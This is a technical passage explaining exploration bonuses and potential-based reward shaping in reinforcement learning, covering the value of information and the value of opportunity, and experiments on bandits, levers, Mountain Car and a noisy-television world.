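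Strauss and colleagues instead use the value of information to set a minimum for the estimated value of the action. The minimum is what the agent could achieve without the observation plus what the observation adds. In the two-box case this is $8+2=10$ if the agent keeps the sure 8 and $5+5=10$ if it destroys that option, so it no longer has an incentive to destroy it. They proved that the minimum never exceeds the action's true value if the agent knows all the quantities exactly. They haven't yet implemented the method, and they warn that errors in the estimates could push the minimum too high.

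### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues build a theory of intrinsic rewards on a similar sum. They treat the agent's whole history $h$ as part of its situation, along with its physical state $s$. An ideal agent then plans through its own learning, taking into account what it would do after each thing it might find out. Write $V(s,h)$ for this agent's expected return, and $h_0$ for its history before it has learned anything. The return splits into two parts:

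$$V(s,h)=\underbrace{V(s,h)-V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth to someone with its original beliefs. If the agent has used its only chance to look in the boxes, keeping the sure 8 gives it an opportunity value of 8 and an information value of 2. Destroying the 8 makes both values 5. A bonus for information value alone therefore rewards the agent for turning opportunity value into information value.

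Their main example is a caterpillar on a weed that gives 21 units of food per step. Moving to a nearby bush uses up 5 units. The bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 units per step, and otherwise gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420. Trying the bush, and returning to the weed if the bush is empty, is worth about 600.

Many common learning algorithms act as if they will never learn anything more. A caterpillar that learns this way compares staying on the weed, worth 420, with moving to the bush for good, worth 280, so it stays and never finds out what the bush holds. Lidayan and colleagues argue that exploration bonuses help because they make up for value that the algorithm overlooks. An ideal agent doesn't always explore either. With a discount factor of 0.8, trying the bush is worth slightly less than staying, so the ideal caterpillar also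 stays on the weed.

Unlike Good's, their value of information includes the effect of good and bad news. Before a caterpillar at the bush has learned anything, its position is worth 637. If it then finds food, the value of information is $3{,}000-637=2{,}363$. If it finds none, the value is $394-637=-243$, because its prospects are worse than before, even though knowing that the bush is empty is useful. The value of information has to be zero or more only on average over what the caterpillar might find.

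The split also helps explain when a bonus misleads. A surprise bonus rewards an agent for watching the noisy television as if the noise carried valuable information, which it doesn't. A penalty for surprise marks unpredictable places as poor opportunities, which helps when those places are dangerous. But Lidayan and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that takes long detours around Times Square because it is penalised for failing to predict the advertisements.

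### Bonuses that cancel out

A designer can let a bonus guide learning without changing which behavior is best. The method is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives each state a number $\phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns the agent a bonus of $\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$. Over an endless run with a bounded potential, the discounted bonuses add up to

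$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big]=-\phi(s_0),$$

because all the later potentials cancel. The total depends only on where the agent started. An agent that walks towards a promising place gets a bonus, but it loses the bonus again when it walks away, so it can't profit by going back and forth.

Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, so it can reflect what the agent has learned. In the two-box case, if the potential is the expected utility of the agent's best available choice and there is no discounting, looking inside raises the potential from 8 to 10, for a bonus of 2. An agent that first destroys the sure 8 gets a bonus of $-3$, then 5 for looking inside, for the same total of 2.

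They proved that a bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best over the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning. They also proved that any bonus without this form makes a worse algorithm look best in at least one environment.

The first result applies to meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm and judges each candidate on its entire run. Ordinary reinforcement learning is different, because training judges a policy by the return from one episode, while the history carries on from episode to episode. For an episode of $N$ steps that starts at training step $t$, the return with the bonus is

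$$G'=G-\phi(h_t)+\gamma^N\phi(h_{t+N}),$$

where $G$ is the real return. The middle term is the same for every policy, but the last one isn't. A policy can therefore gain by ending the episode with a high potential, even at some cost to the task.

This can go wrong if the potential has no upper limit, because the agent can keep raising it. For example, if the potential counts the different pictures the agent has seen, a policy that watches static adds about $N$ new pictures per episode and never runs out. It can also go wrong if the potential is bounded but can fall, because the agent can then raise it repeatedly. If the potential is the error on the latest prediction, a policy gains by ending every episode at a noisy television. A potential equal to the world model's current accuracy would have a similar fault, since a model that forgot between episodes could relearn during each one.

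Lidayan and colleagues therefore require a potential that is bounded and never falls. Such a potential must level off, so for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a point in training after which it rises by less than $\varepsilon$ in total. Because no policy can lower the potential, the bonus from then on favours the chosen policy over any other by less than $\varepsilon$. A policy that maximizes the combined return is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible real return.

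The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If one ends early, the designer has to add the rest of its bonus at the last step. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the potential takes to level off. In a large world with many useless things to discover, a bounded potential could still be rising when training ends.

### Bandits, levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues tested the meta-learning result on a simple gambling problem. An agent has ten pulls on two slot-machine arms and doesn't know which one pays out 90% of the time and which pays out 10%. The outer process started with agents that tried both arms too often. To discourage this, the researchers used the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid out as the potential. On average over ten runs, the shaped training found good agents sooner and still reached the best strategy.

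When the same count was then used directly as a bonus, training settled on an agent that stuck too long with the first arm that paid out. If the 10% arm happened to pay out first, the agent did best under the combined reward by continuing to pull it, whatever the later results.

In the ordinary reinforcement learning experiment, an agent chose among 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the bonus used the number of different levers tried so far as its potential, the agent explored more than it did without a bonus and still learned to pull the right lever every time. When the bonus instead rewarded the entropy of its last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the right lever and others, giving up real reward to keep its own behavior random.

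The Mountain Car experiment used a standard control task. A car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on one slope. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. The researchers compared three bonuses, again over ten runs:

| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | The car learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus |
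| Potential equal to the current distance | The bonus did no harm but didn't help |
| Potential equal to the greatest distance so far | The car learned to reach the flag sooner |

Lidayan and colleagues think the second bonus didn't help because the car lost it whenever it rolled back down, which the car must do to build up speed. The greatest distance reached so far never decreases and can't exceed the width of the track, so it meets both conditions of the theorem. It rewards the car for finding out how to get farther, but not for going back to a height it has already reached.

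They also converted the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues. The test world was a row of eight positions, with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end. With a large enough weight on the original bonus, the agent always ended up watching the television. The converted bonus is made of two potentials. One is an ordinary potential for unfamiliar positions, which the agent loses again when it leaves. The other equals the world model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test transitions, smoothed over time. With this bonus, the agent found the reward sooner than with no bonus and kept collecting it.

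The second part also prevents gaming by forgetting. If the world model forgets something and relearns it, its accuracy only returns to its earlier best, so the potential doesn't rise. But the researchers chose the test transitions by hand, in a world with eight positions. For larger worlds, they suggest periodically replacing the test set with transitions that the model predicts badly. Each new set would let the potential rise again, and the worst-predicted transitions might be mostly noise.
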